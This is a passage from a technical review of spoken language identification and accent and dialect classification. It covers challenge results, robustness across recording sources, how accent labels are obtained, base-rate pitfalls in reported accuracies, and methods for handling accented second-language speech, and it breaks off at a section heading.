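Chen and colleagues let teams use almost any data and any pretrained model that could run offline on the organisers' server. Teams uploaded whole systems and saw only the scores, which made it hard to tune their systems to the test. The task covered 154 languages, and each system had to identify the language and transcribe the speech. The organisers' paper lists 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects in the evaluation, for a total of 242 varieties. For dialect recordings, the correct answer is the language, so Austrian German counts as German.

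A system's final place depended on its average rank over six measures: LID accuracy, the character error rate (CER), the standard deviation of CER across languages, the average CER over the system's worst fifteen languages, and both accuracy and CER on accents and dialects. Three teams submitted five systems, and all five ranked above the self-supervised baselines. No system won on every measure, but each team came first on at least one.

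The table shows the baselines and the winner, from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). All figures are percentages. CER counts wrongly inserted characters, so it can exceed 100%.

| System | LID | Dialect LID | CER | Dialect CER | CER, worst 15 | CER spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 55.9 | 27.2 | 72.0 | 79.0 | 122.1 | 38.3 |
| XLSR-53 | 53.8 | 18.8 | 51.9 | 74.5 | 92.8 | 19.4 |
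| XLS-R 300M | 72.6 | 30.5 | 53.0 | 74.5 | 104.3 | 31.4 |
| XLS-R 1B | 71.0 | 32.7 | 53.5 | 68.0 | 110.0 | 31.4 |
| MMS 1B | 74.6 | 40.4 | 57.1 | 65.9 | 118.8 | 33.5 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 76.6 | 40.9 | 46.7 | 68.9 | 97.9 | 29.6 |
| XEUS | 76.4 | 33.6 | 40.2 | 68.7 | 82.5 | 25.2 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 42.3 | 54.7 | 43.2 | 44.3 | 122.9 | 41.0 |
| OWSM 4B | 64.8 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 109.5 | 122.8 | 50.0 |
| TalTech | 86.8 | 56.6 | 27.4 | 50.0 | 82.5 | 23.9 |

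The first seven are frozen encoders with a small transformer trained on the challenge data. Whisper and OWSM, an open model of the same kind, ran without further training and do not support all the languages.

TalTech's system identifies the language first and then chooses a speech recogniser for it. Its identifier has two parts. One pools the output of the frozen encoder from SeamlessM4T, Meta's translation model, into an embedding and classifies it. The other returns to the older phonotactic approach. A multilingual recogniser turns the speech into probabilities of Latin letters, and a separate decoder for each language measures how well those letters fit that language's vocabulary and usual pairs of word fragments. These decoders need only written text in the language.

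On the development data, the embedding part reached 85.3% accuracy and the text-based part 70.7%. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 89.9%, with 31% fewer errors than the embedding part alone. On the dialect development data, the embedding part reached 80.5%, the text-based part 73.2%, and the combination 84.9%. The embedding part did worse on dialects while the text-based part did slightly better, perhaps because spelling-like patterns vary less between accents than sounds do. But the two sets contain different languages, so this comparison is only rough.

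Wrong language labels also increase transcription errors. On the development data, TalTech's recognisers had a character error rate (CER) of 7.9% with the true labels and 11.7% with predicted labels.

In the final test, TalTech came first on LID accuracy, CER and dialect LID, second on dialect CER, fourth on the worst fifteen languages and fifth on spread. On the worst fifteen it did no better than the XEUS baseline. Its lead over Whisper was 44.5 points on standard LID but only 1.9 on dialects, probably because the dialect recordings are mostly in widely spoken languages that Whisper supports.

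TalTech's dialect accuracy was 30 points below its standard accuracy in the test, but only 5 points below on the development data. Its dialect accuracy fell from 84.9% on the development data to 56.6% in the test, and that of the organisers' XEUS baseline fell from 79.1% to 33.6%. The hidden dialect test covered more varieties and drew on four corpora that the development set lacked. The 30-point gap is therefore hard to interpret, because the fall may be due to unfamiliar dialects, unfamiliar recordings, or both.

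Some of TalTech's confusions seem to have causes other than dialect. The system labelled German recordings as Luxembourgish or Dutch, which are closely related to German, but it also labelled Greek as Highland Puebla Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, and Arabic as Northeastern Thai. Alumäe and Fedorchenko suspect that the training data for Nahuatl and Northeastern Thai was poor. The system also often labelled recordings marked as Lungga, a language of the Solomon Islands, as Ganda, a language of Uganda. These may not be errors, because the languages' standard codes, "lga" and "lug", are easy to mix up and the recordings themselves may be mislabelled.

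In *Improving Multilingual Speech Models on ML-SUPERB 2.0*, the second-placed team, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), fine-tuned an MMS encoder. It identified the language correctly for 80.2% of the development speech overall but only 2.4% in the 20 languages with at most five training clips, which implies about 93% in the others. Adding Common Voice recordings for about 22 weak languages raised accuracy in those 20 languages from 2.4% to 40.0%.

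### When the recordings change

Derrida and colleagues distorted the FLEURS test recordings in one way at a time and ran MMS-LID-126 on them. The speakers and sentences stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy is due to the distortion alone. The last column gives the accuracy of a version of the model that they trained on that kind of distortion.

| Recording | MMS-LID-126 | Trained for it |
|---|---|---|
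| Clean | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Wind | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| Clipping (overloaded sound) | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| Everyday background noise | 84.2% | 89.4% |
| Background conversation | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| LPC-10 speech codec | 71.4% | 92.2% |

The codec, which compresses speech heavily for transmission, multiplied the error rate by eight. Robustness came mainly from training on similar audio. Training on speech processed by the codec recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training on a mixture of other conditions left accuracy at about 69%. Methods that explicitly train a network to ignore recording conditions did not help consistently either.

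Real changes of source have similar effects. *A Compact End-to-End Model with Local and Global Context* (2022) reports that TitaNet-LID, trained on VoxLingua107, had a macro accuracy of only 77.9% on the 82 FLEURS languages covered by its training data. By 2025 that gap had closed. In *Geolocation-Aware Robust Spoken Language Identification* (2025), Wang, Shim and colleagues fine-tuned an MMS encoder on VoxLingua107 alone and got 95.8% on FLEURS, slightly more than on VoxLingua107 itself (94.2%). However, the same model was less accurate on other test sets, with 86.7% on telephone calls, 85.6% on speeches from the European Parliament and 73.4% on ML-SUPERB's dialect development set.

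The same researchers also trained the network to predict where each language is spoken, so that it would represent dialects of the same language more similarly. This raised accuracy to 78.8% on dialects and 89.5% on parliamentary speech. Adding training data from all the other test corpora then raised parliamentary accuracy to 99.0%. The network may have learned to cope with parliamentary recordings in general, or it may have reached the same score by learning which voices and microphones go with which of the 16 languages.

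Earlier work that Fernandes and Choudhary cite shows how large such effects can be. In one study of Indian languages, the equal error rate was 11.8% on the training corpus and 43.3% on a different corpus. In another study, accuracy was 98.2% for speakers in the training data and 90.8% for new speakers.

The paper's own model, Anuvani-LID, offers some evidence that a network can retain information about which corpus a clip came from without relying on it to identify the language. A linear probe on the model's output identified the corpus 90% of the time, against 25% for always guessing the largest corpus. Removing the directions that carried this information changed LID performance by only 0.1 points. The test covers only what a linear probe can find. The network had also trained on 54,643 hours from many collections, so a model trained on one corpus per language might well behave differently.

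### Close relatives, short clips and mixed speech

A clip's language can be hard to label even when the recording is perfect. In a test on 23 varieties, 61% of Anuvani-LID's errors were confusions within the same language family. It labelled 4.7% of Hindi clips as Maithili and 4.0% of Urdu clips as Hindi. The Indian census counted Maithili as Hindi until 2001 and still groups 56 mother tongues under "Hindi", so some of these errors depend on how officials classify languages. VoxLingua107 has separate labels for Norwegian and Nynorsk, and its first model often confused them. Chen and colleagues removed Norwegian from their challenge because Nynorsk is a written standard with no clear counterpart in speech.

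Clip length matters just as much. Valk and Alumäe's model had an error rate of 13.4% on clips under five seconds and 6.6% on longer ones. Anuvani-LID had a macro-F1 of 0.764 on FLEURS clips cut to one second, and at most 0.35 in nearly all conditions when they were cut to a quarter of a second. It was trained on many short clips, so a lack of them in training cannot explain much of the drop.

Code-switching, or changing language within a conversation or sentence, makes a single label partly wrong. The usual solution is to label the clip with its main language. The inserted pieces are very short, with more than half lasting 200 to 400 milliseconds in one dataset that Fernandes and Choudhary cite. When they tested Anuvani-LID on Hindi mixed with English, it labelled 28% of the clips as Urdu and 23% as English. The test counts both as errors, although English was present and spoken Urdu has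 the same grammar as Hindi. They recommend labelling such speech moment by moment rather than giving each clip one label.

### Encoders and audio language models in 2026

Fernandes and Choudhary also gave the same clips to specialist identifiers and general audio models. The table shows macro-F1 on ten major languages over 37 recording conditions, on the clips in that set that last five seconds or less, and on all 23 varieties.

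| System | Ten languages | Short clips | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anuvani-LID | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.863 | 0.658 | 0.710 |
| Sarvam Saaras v3 | 0.847 | 0.736 | 0.346 |
| MMS-LID-126 | 0.826 | 0.641 | 0.686 (15 languages) |
| Voxlect Indic-Whisper | 0.779 | 0.554 | 0.713 |
| GPT-audio | 0.735 | 0.364 | 0.384 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 0.719 | 0.433 | 0.482 (15 languages) |

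The two general audio language models, Gemini and GPT-audio, received a list of possible answers, with ten options in the ten-language test, while Anuvani-LID always chose among 23. Gemini did significantly better than Anuvani-LID on six sets of long sentences read aloud. These contain many recognisable words, and a language model has a large vocabulary. With one second of audio, this advantage disappeared, and Gemini's macro-F1 on FLEURS fell to 0.520.

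Anuvani-LID has a clear lead for low-resource languages. Its F1 was above 0.90 for Bodo, Dogri, Santali, Kashmiri and Sindhi, each with under 600 hours of training speech. Some of this lead comes from overlap in the data, because the 23-variety test uses new speakers from a collection that also supplied training data. But Anuvani-LID beat Gemini by 24 points on one-second clips from that collection and by the same margin on one-second clips from FLEURS, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

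Anuvani-LID also shows that a classifier on a frozen encoder may identify languages poorly. In an early experiment on 20 languages, such a classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.362, against 0.840 when the whole network was trained. Before fine-tuning, linear probes identified language best from blocks 9 to 11 of 17 (about 0.56) and worst from the last block (0.13). Speaker information usually peaks in earlier blocks, so a benchmark that takes one fixed layer from every encoder can favour either speaker or language recognition.

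## Accent and dialect as test labels

Accent and dialect labels depend on where someone decides that one variety stops and the next begins, whereas two recordings either come from the same person or don't, even if a dataset mislabels them. *Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for 11 groups of languages, defines a dialect as the variety of a language that a regional or social group speaks, with its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. "Accent" usually refers only to pronunciation, rhythm and intonation, so saying "lift" for "elevator" is a difference of dialect but not of accent.

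Accent also varies by degree. A woman who moved from Glasgow to London at twenty may sound Scottish to her colleagues and English to her parents, but most test sets give her only one of those labels. *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for traits of English speakers, uses the classifier's probability to soften the label, so that 0.9 becomes a "distinct" Scottish accent and 0.5 a "likely" one. A probability expresses confidence, and a classifier can be confident about a faint accent, though confidence and strength of accent may go together in practice. Native speakers rated synthetic speech in five Chinese varieties for how dialectal it sounded, and ranking the varieties by *Voxlect*'s average probabilities gave the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

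### Where one variety stops

Dialects change gradually from one region to the next, and classifiers make many of their errors between neighbouring dialects. In *Voxlect*, the largest confusion within Mandarin (21.3%) is between Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu, which are spoken in neighbouring regions. In Spanish, the classifier often mistakes Central American and Caribbean speech for the Andean and Pacific variety (16.2%), but it confuses European Spanish with Latin American varieties less often.

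Some of the other boundaries between labels are political. Hindi is an official language of India and Urdu of Pakistan, so test sets list them separately, although everyday speech in the two is largely the same. Of the 23 labels in *Voxlect*'s Indian set, these two have the lowest accuracy, 64.6% for Hindi and 64.1% for Urdu. The classifier labels 12.5% of Hindi clips as Urdu and 17.1% of Urdu clips as Hindi. Counting them as one language would, without any change to the model, raise accuracy to 77.1% on the Hindi clips and 81.2% on the Urdu clips, close to the average for the whole set.

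The International Organization for Standardization lists 28 varieties under the single code for Arabic, and even this understates the differences between cities and between town and country, according to *NADI 2026*, a report on a yearly contest in processing Arabic dialects (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026). *Voxlect* divides Arabic into five groups, while a recent training collection divides it by country, into 20. *Arab Voices* (2026), a survey of Arabic speech data, finds that the dialect taxonomies in earlier work are inconsistent.

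Modern Standard Arabic, one of the usual Arabic labels, is the formal language of news and official speeches, not a regional dialect. A newsreader from Cairo and one from Rabat may both use it at work but not at home, so the label describes the occasion more than the speaker. An early study, *Automatic Dialect Detection in Arabic Broadcast Speech* (Ali, Dehak and colleagues, 2015), reports 100% accuracy in separating the standard language from dialect, but only 59.2% in distinguishing between the standard and four regional dialects.

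### Where the labels come from

The cheapest way to get accent labels is to ask the speakers. Common Voice volunteers describe their own accents, but at very different levels of detail. *Vox-Profile* and *Voxlect* discard speakers labelled "British", since that could mean a Welsh accent, a Scottish accent or one of several accents from England.

Nationality is easy to look up for celebrities, and ParaSpeechCaps, a collection of described voices, used language models to extract it from Wikipedia. Errors typically involve emigrants or their children, whose accent doesn't match their nationality. *Vox-Profile* rejects nationality as a label for this reason and instead groups many non-native speakers by the family of their first language, such as Slavic or Romance. The drawback is that native speakers of Spanish and French get the same accent label.

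The place of recording is a misleading label for accent when speakers have travelled. One collection of Nigerian English comes from volunteers in Lagos and London, and labelling by place would have marked the London volunteers' accents as British. Place also tends to determine the recording equipment, as with the Ethiopian broadcasts in NIST's 2022 language test.

A listener can also assign the label. Ali and colleagues compared their classifier's errors with hand-made labels of Arabic broadcasts, and discuss those errors in light of speakers who switch between dialect and the standard language. Any single label for a clip that contains such a switch will be partly wrong.

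The newest method is to have a model label the accents and people check the labels. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), Gemini sorted online clips into 23 English accents. At least three people then reviewed each label in a subset of 230 clips, ten per accent, and a further step settled their disagreements. Reviewers can correct a wrong label, but they may accept a plausible one that they would not have chosen themselves. They also never hear Scottish speakers whom Gemini labelled with another accent, unless those clips are in the subset. The clips for each accent are therefore likely to be the easiest for Gemini to classify. This matters less for testing transcription, which is the benchmark's purpose, than it would for testing Gemini's accent recognition.

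Accent labels produced by a classifier need checking even when the classifier gives them a high probability. In *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, He and Beigi (2026) used an accent classifier to label outside recordings, kept only those labeled with a probability of at least 0.95, and trained a new classifier on them together with the original data. They conclude that filtering by confidence is not enough when the outside recordings differ from the original ones.

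### What always answering "American" would score

In March 2026, Thebaud and colleagues tested whether audio language models can match voices from VoxCeleb1. Their prompt also asked for a description of each speaker, so they could count how often a model named an accent and how often that accent was correct. They judged accents against the speaker's nationality, accepting narrower answers ("London" for a Briton) but not broader ones ("Hispanic" for a Mexican).

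The speakers are 63.86% American, 17.18% British and 4.31% Canadian, and none of the 33 other nationalities reaches 3%. A program that always answers "American" is right about 64% of the time. One that correctly identifies every British speaker and labels everyone else American is right 81% of the time, and one that also identifies every Canadian is right 85.4% of the time. The best model's reported accuracy was 84.99%.

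The reported accuracies also depend on how often each model named an accent. Audio Flamingo 3 named one in 47.95% of its answers and had an accuracy of 59.06%, which is possible only if the accuracy leaves out the answers that named none. The table assumes the same for every model. The column "Right in all answers" counts an answer without an accent as wrong. The last column shows the highest score that always answering "American" could get on the answers that named an accent, which it would reach if the answers that named no accent were all about speakers from other countries.

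| Model | Named an accent | Reported accuracy | Right in all answers | "American" at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.9% | 83.3% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 82.9% | 82.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.8% | 75.5% | 57.9% | 83.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.0% | 59.1% | 28.3% | 100% |

If the test clips have about the same mix of nationalities as the speakers, the two Gemini models and GPT-4o-audio do better than always answering "American", even in the worst case, so they must have recognised some other accents. Qwen's 75.5% looks 12 points better than the base rate but may not be. This reading of the figures is not certain. For the first four models, accuracy and naming rate are oddly close, which is what we would expect if accuracy covered all answers and nearly every named accent were right. In that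 case Qwen would beat the base rate too, but Audio Flamingo 3's figures would be impossible.

Macro accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each nationality, would have avoided most of this, because always answering "American" is right for only one of the 36 nationalities and scores 2.8%.

### Vox-Profile and Voxlect

*Vox-Profile* combines 11 English datasets and defines two accent classification tasks. The broad task has three labels (North America, the British Isles and everything else). The narrow task has 16, some for regions such as Oceania and others for the family of the speaker's first language. Clips last at least three seconds. As in SUPERB, a small network classifies accents using a weighted average of the encoder's layers, though some versions also fine-tune the encoder.

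| Model | Broad: accuracy | Broad: macro-F1 | Narrow: accuracy | Narrow: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 74.6% | 0.638 | 42.3% | 0.363 |
| HuBERT Large | 85.4% | 0.841 | 49.1% | 0.443 |
| WavLM Large | 92.9% | 0.884 | 65.7% | 0.617 |
| Whisper Tiny | 89.1% | 0.831 | 54.1% | 0.484 |
| Whisper Large | 92.8% | 0.889 | 75.8% | 0.724 |

ECAPA-TDNN, the model specialized for speaker recognition, comes last on both tasks, so telling thousands of people apart evidently does not require a detailed representation of accent. Whisper Tiny is more accurate than the far larger HuBERT Large on both tasks, though its macro-F1 on the broad task is slightly lower. It does this even though Whisper learned to produce the same transcript whatever the accent. Doing so requires handling different pronunciations, and its encoder seems to retain information about them.

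The models do less well on unfamiliar data. *Vox-Profile* had an accuracy of 83.9% and a macro-F1 of 0.770 on the British Isles dataset, which was also one of its training sources. On VCTK, which was not used in training, it had an accuracy of 72.6% and a macro-F1 of 0.423. The two datasets use different labels, so the change of source may explain only part of the gap. An older classifier built on Common Voice was 14.5 percentage points less accurate than *Vox-Profile* on the British Isles dataset and 6.3 points less accurate on VCTK.

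*Voxlect* extends the design to other languages, using over two million clips from 30 collections. It leaves the pretrained weights frozen but adds small trainable layers inside the encoder. The WavLM+ model in the table was trained only on English.

| Language group | Labels | WavLM+ accuracy | Whisper Large accuracy | Whisper Large macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 79.4% | 83.0% | 0.755 |
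| Arabic | 5 | 79.2% | 94.2% | 0.923 |
| Mandarin and Cantonese | 8 | 79.5% | 82.5% | 0.702 |
| Languages of India, with English | 23 | 63.8% | 77.1% | 0.767 |
| Thai | 4 | 91.0% | 96.3% | 0.943 |
| Spanish | 6 | 66.2% | 77.8% | 0.789 |
| Italian | 3 | 64.0% | 73.9% | 0.745 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3 | 97.0% | 98.6% | 0.980 |

A task with fewer labels can still be hard, as with Italian and Brazilian Portuguese. On the Indian set, Whisper Large had a macro-F1 of 0.659 for clips of up to six seconds and 0.971 for longer ones, but on Mandarin its scores were nearly identical (0.702 and 0.701). Longer clips contain more words, which help most when the labels are separate languages.

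### Choosing between two descriptions

The trait test in SpeakerCard-1M avoids open-ended answers. A model hears a voice and chooses between two written descriptions that differ in one trait, so guessing gives 50%. Peng and colleagues report these results for accent:

| Model | Accent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Their own audio-text model | 97.43% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 95.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.62% |
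| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.35% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 81.51% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.88% |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 70.12% |
| GPT audio mini | 60.92% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 46.28% |

The base rate also matters here, because the false accent is drawn at random from the other accents on the list, while the true one is usually a common accent. Suppose that 64% of the speakers are labeled "American" and the list has ten accents. A program that picks "American" whenever it is an option, and otherwise guesses, gets every American right. For the other speakers, it is wrong when the false accent is American (one time in nine) and right half the time in the remaining cases. It would score about 80% without using the audio. Kimi-Audio's 81.51% is close to that, while Qwen3-Omni and the two Gemini models score well above it.

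Peng and colleagues used automatic classifiers to produce the accent labels that their test treats as correct answers. They checked only the sex and age labels against outside records, for 200 speakers, and describe the accent labels as noisier than the sex labels, especially in Mandarin. They also trained their own model on labels from the same classifiers, so its score of 97.43% partly measures how well it learned to reproduce the classifiers' output.

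### Speech or recording conditions

The Indian set in *Voxlect* includes English, and the classifier got 100.0% of the English clips right. No other label exceeded 87.0%. English is distinctive in this set, but Tamil is unrelated to Hindi or Bengali, and the classifier recognised only 78.0% of Tamil clips. English is also the only label whose recordings come from Common Voice, while all the others come from IndicVoices, so the classifier could have scored 100% on English by telling the two collections apart. The same problem affects Cantonese, which comes from Common Voice while the Mandarin varieties come from another source. Its clear separation from Mandarin is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

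A classifier can also score well on accent tests by recognising the speakers. L2-ARCTIC has 24 non-native speakers of English, four for each of six first languages. He and Beigi first split the recordings at random, so the same people appeared in training and test, and their DistilHuBERT classifier identified the first language correctly 99.76% of the time. A network that had only learned to recognise the 24 voices could do as well. When they held out one speaker per language, accuracy fell to 81.40%, still far above the 17% expected from guessing. The classifier from the random split was 44.52% accurate on other collections.

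In the reverse test, classifiers trained only on the other collections scored well on those collections but below 17% on L2-ARCTIC, no better than chance. The training data were very unbalanced, which may explain part of the failure, but a classifier that had learned what a Korean or Hindi accent sounds like should have done better than chance.

For Arabic, *VoxArabica* (2023), which describes a dialect-aware transcription system, cites earlier evidence that dialect identification models encode the speaker's sex and the recording channel. *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification* (Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2023) found that a change in the source of the recordings was a major problem. Self-training on new recordings reduced the problem but might not solve it in realistic conditions.

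The main test in the 2026 contest used new speech that the organisers collected from 18 cities in six countries. They told teams only that the six were among the 20 countries in the training labels, so teams could not rule out the other 14. The baseline, an ECAPA-TDNN, scored 81.19% on familiar material and 28.70% on the new speech. The best team reached 56.15%, and five of the top six entries used models specialised for Arabic.

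A fall in accuracy like the baseline's can have causes other than learning microphones instead of dialects. The new speech may be harder, or its speakers may sound less typical of their countries. But the best team recovered about half of the lost accuracy on the same recordings, so the recordings contained evidence of dialect that the baseline missed. A firmer test would take each region's speech from several collections and keep one collection per region out of training. *Voxlect* has not yet tested this kind of transfer, for example from read to natural speech, so its 94.2% on Arabic applies only to the collections it trained on.

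## When accent is mistaken for language

Suppose a woman from Delhi rings an emergency line and speaks English with a strong Hindi accent. If a language identifier sends her to a Hindi interpreter, it has identified her first language (L1) instead of the language she is speaking. The usual tests rarely catch this error. The speakers in FLEURS read aloud in their L1, and VoxLingua107 probably contains mostly L1 speech too. In these datasets, a Hindi accent therefore nearly always occurs in Hindi speech, and a system can score well by recognising either the accent or the language. Speech in a language that the speaker learned later (L2) separates accent from language.

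Bafna and Wiesner argue that current identifiers rely on accent. They show that accuracy falls on L2 speech, and that the wrong answers tend to be the speaker's L1 or a related language. Most of the models they tested do about as well when the pieces of a recording play in reverse order. They infer from this that the models use short runs of sounds, which carry the accent, and make little use of words and sentences.

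### Where the errors go

They mainly test an ECAPA-TDNN trained on VoxLingua107. The table gives its accuracy averaged over accents. "Mainstream" English means US, British and Canadian accents. EdAcc is a collection of conversations in many accents of English.

| Test speech | Mainstream accents | L2 accents |
|---|---|---|
| English, Common Voice | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| English, EdAcc | 73% | 55.8% |
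| German, Common Voice | 93.4% | 61.3% |
| French, Common Voice | 97.5% | 80.1% |

(The text of the paper swaps the two L2 figures for English, giving 55.8% for Common Voice and 57% for EdAcc. The values here follow its table of results.)

The model's errors on L2 speech often favour the speaker's first language, which suggests that accent contributes to the errors and not just that L2 speech is harder to identify. Dutch accounts for 82.6% of the errors on Dutch-accented English, Portuguese for half of those on Brazilian-accented English, and Polish for a third of those on Polish-accented German. If the errors were spread evenly over the other 106 languages, each would get less than 1%. A poor microphone might well cause errors, but it would not normally make the model mistake Dutch speakers' speech for Dutch and Filipino speakers' for Tagalog.

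In the same figures, the model correctly identifies more than half of L2 English when every accent is weighted equally. An accent classifier would label nearly all of it as some other language, so the model is not literally classifying accents.

### Playing the pieces in reverse order

Bafna and Wiesner tested how much the models depend on the order of sounds. They cut recordings of at least ten seconds into pieces of equal length, put the pieces in reverse order, and ran the models again. For example, a twelve-second recording cut into two-second pieces plays as 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, with the speech inside each piece still running forwards. If a model relies on phrases longer than two seconds, its accuracy should drop.

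They compared the ECAPA-TDNN with an MMS identifier trained on FLEURS and with GEO, an MMS encoder that Wiesner and other colleagues had first trained to locate speech on a map. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on English with non-American accents.

| Length of pieces | ECAPA-TDNN | MMS | GEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | −4.4% | −5.6% | −37.0% |
| 0.5 seconds | −1.9% | −0.9% | −15.8% |
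| 1 second | +0.7% | +1.1% | −6.0% |
| 2 seconds | −0.2% | −0.4% | −3.2% |
| 4 seconds | +0.4% | 0.0% | −2.4% |

ECAPA-TDNN and MMS lose almost nothing until the pieces shrink to a quarter of a second, so they almost certainly don't use word order. It is less clear whether they use words at all. A half-second piece is long enough for a short word, so a system that spotted "the" and "because" would pass this test easily without being an accent classifier. Even a quarter of a second holds two or three sounds. GEO also loses little on American English (6.7% at a quarter of a second), perhaps because those recordings contain more evidence for English than the model needs.

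### Shorter and longer windows

A model might make no use of order and still combine evidence from distant parts of a recording. In a second experiment, Bafna and Wiesner again cut recordings of over ten seconds into pieces, but had the model label each piece separately and took the most common label as the answer for the whole recording. Accuracy should increase with the length of the pieces if the model needs context, but stay about the same if it only adds up local clues.

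The table gives accuracy on accents other than American. In the Speech Accent Archive (SAA), every speaker reads the same passage, so differences in wording cannot affect the result.

| Model and recordings | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, EdAcc | 23.5% | 39.8% | 51.5% | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, SAA | 27.1% | 49.0% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| MMS, EdAcc | 21.0% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
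| MMS, SAA | 51.4% | 85.4% | 91.0% | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| GEO, EdAcc | 55.9% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| GEO, SAA | 86.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 88.5% |

ECAPA-TDNN's steady gain is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. An accent classifier should become more confident that the language is Dutch as it hears more Dutch-accented speech, yet this model moves towards English. Bafna and Wiesner conclude that it does capture long-range dependencies. The gain may have a simpler cause, since a vote gives a barely preferred label as much weight as a near-certain one, while the network's own pooling does not. Under either explanation, the longer pieces contain evidence of English that the model can use.

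GEO's error rate on the SAA, by contrast, falls from 11.5% with eight-second pieces to 2.8% with one-second pieces. Bafna and Wiesner suspect that GEO has overfitted to long sequences from common native accents. Cutting the input into pieces of a second or two is therefore an easy way to reduce GEO's errors and, to a lesser degree, those of MMS, but it makes ECAPA-TDNN worse. All the test speech is English, so the experiment cannot show how cutting affects error rates in other languages.

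### Why the map-trained model is an exception

Foley, Wiesner and colleagues (2024) introduced GEO in *Where are you from?*. They recorded internet streams of radio stations around the world, kept about 3,750 hours of speech, and trained an encoder to predict each station's location. These labels need no manual annotation, and since FM signals carry only about 70 kilometres, people near a station can presumably understand its broadcasts. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder to identify the languages in FLEURS, where it reached 96.7%, compared with 96.1% for the same encoder without the radio training.

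GEO is the most accurate of the three models on accented English, even though it was trained to predict where speakers come from, a task that seems likely to produce an accent classifier. It is also the most sensitive to the order of its input. Bafna and Wiesner take these two results as a sign that modelling sequences makes language identification more robust to accents.

The radio data are another possible explanation. Foley and colleagues note that English appears in most of their locations, so GEO's training probably included English in many local accents, which would help whether or not the model used the order of sounds. MMS also complicates the comparison, because it is about as insensitive to order as ECAPA-TDNN but is 15 points more accurate than that model on eight-second pieces of the SAA, nearly matching GEO. Three models that differ in size, pretraining and training data are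 too few to separate these influences.

GEO might also have learned to recognise the sound of particular stations. To check this, Foley and colleagues looked at which moments of a recording the model weighted most. In the example they show, the silences, where line noise is easiest to detect, got no weight. That is reassuring, but a transmitter or microphone also changes the sound of the voice itself, and this check would not detect that.

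Wang and colleagues, whose gains on dialects came from a similar idea, used geography in nearly the opposite way, giving Indian and American English the same location. This did not reliably improve accuracy. They tried 16 ways of feeding the predicted location back into the encoder, and accuracy on ML-SUPERB's dialect development set ranged from 68.8% to 80.7%. Half of the versions did worse than the model without geography, which scored 73.4%.

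### Adding the sequence of sounds

If a language identifier makes errors because it ignores the order of sounds, giving it that order should help. Bafna and Wiesner ran each recording through a recogniser that transcribes speech in any language into phonetic symbols. A small transformer processes the symbols in order, and its output is joined to the frozen ECAPA-TDNN embedding just before the final classification layer. They trained the new parts on VoxLingua107, the same data used to train the original model.

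The table compares this system with ECAPA-TDNN alone, the phone sequences alone, and a simple average of the two models' probabilities. The results here weight every recording equally, so accents with more recordings count for more.

| Test speech | ECAPA-TDNN | Phones alone | Average of the two | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 English, Common Voice | 34.5% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 68.9% |
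| L2 English, EdAcc | 47.9% | 37.3% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| L2 German and French, Common Voice | 63.8% | 48.4% | 66.8% | 73.0% |
| FLEURS | 89.3% | 52.9% | 89.5% | 86.6% |

The jointly trained system doubles accuracy on L2 English in Common Voice and gains 9 to 10 points on the other accented sets. It loses 2.7 points on FLEURS, which means a quarter more errors. Averaging loses no accuracy on FLEURS but brings less than half of the gain on accented speech. Phone sequences alone identify languages poorly, but their errors are much less tied to the speaker's accent.

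Bafna and Wiesner go a little far in considering their hypothesis about sequences validated. Phonetic symbols add more than order, because a recogniser trained on transcribed speech has also learned to ignore much of the voice and the microphone. When they replaced the symbols with ordered clusters of wav2vec 2.0 vectors, learned without transcripts, scores for L2 English on Common Voice reached only 48.1% to 51.5%. So much of the benefit seems to depend on having phones. Training the same system on shuffled phones would show how much the order contributes.

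In an earlier remedy, *Improving Language Identification of Accented Speech*, Kukk and Alumäe (2022) combined a fine-tuned XLS-R encoder with a text classifier applied to ordinarily spelled transcripts from an English and an Estonian speech recogniser. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 69.5% on L2 Estonian and from 74.6% to 90.5% on L2-ARCTIC, while the VoxLingua107 score stayed at 95.3%. They deliberately weighted the two classifiers equally, because weights tuned on native speech, where the encoder is far better, would have given the text classifier almost no influence and removed its protection against accents.

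Kukk and Alumäe's remedy does not measurably reduce accuracy on native speech, but its two recognisers were for the same two languages as the accented tests. With only the English recogniser, the text classifier correctly identified 20.2% of native Estonian speech. The phonetic version does not need a recogniser for each language. However, they also cite an older study in which L2 accents tripled the errors of phonotactic systems, so working from sequences of sounds does not guarantee robustness to accents either.

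### Removing one direction from the vector

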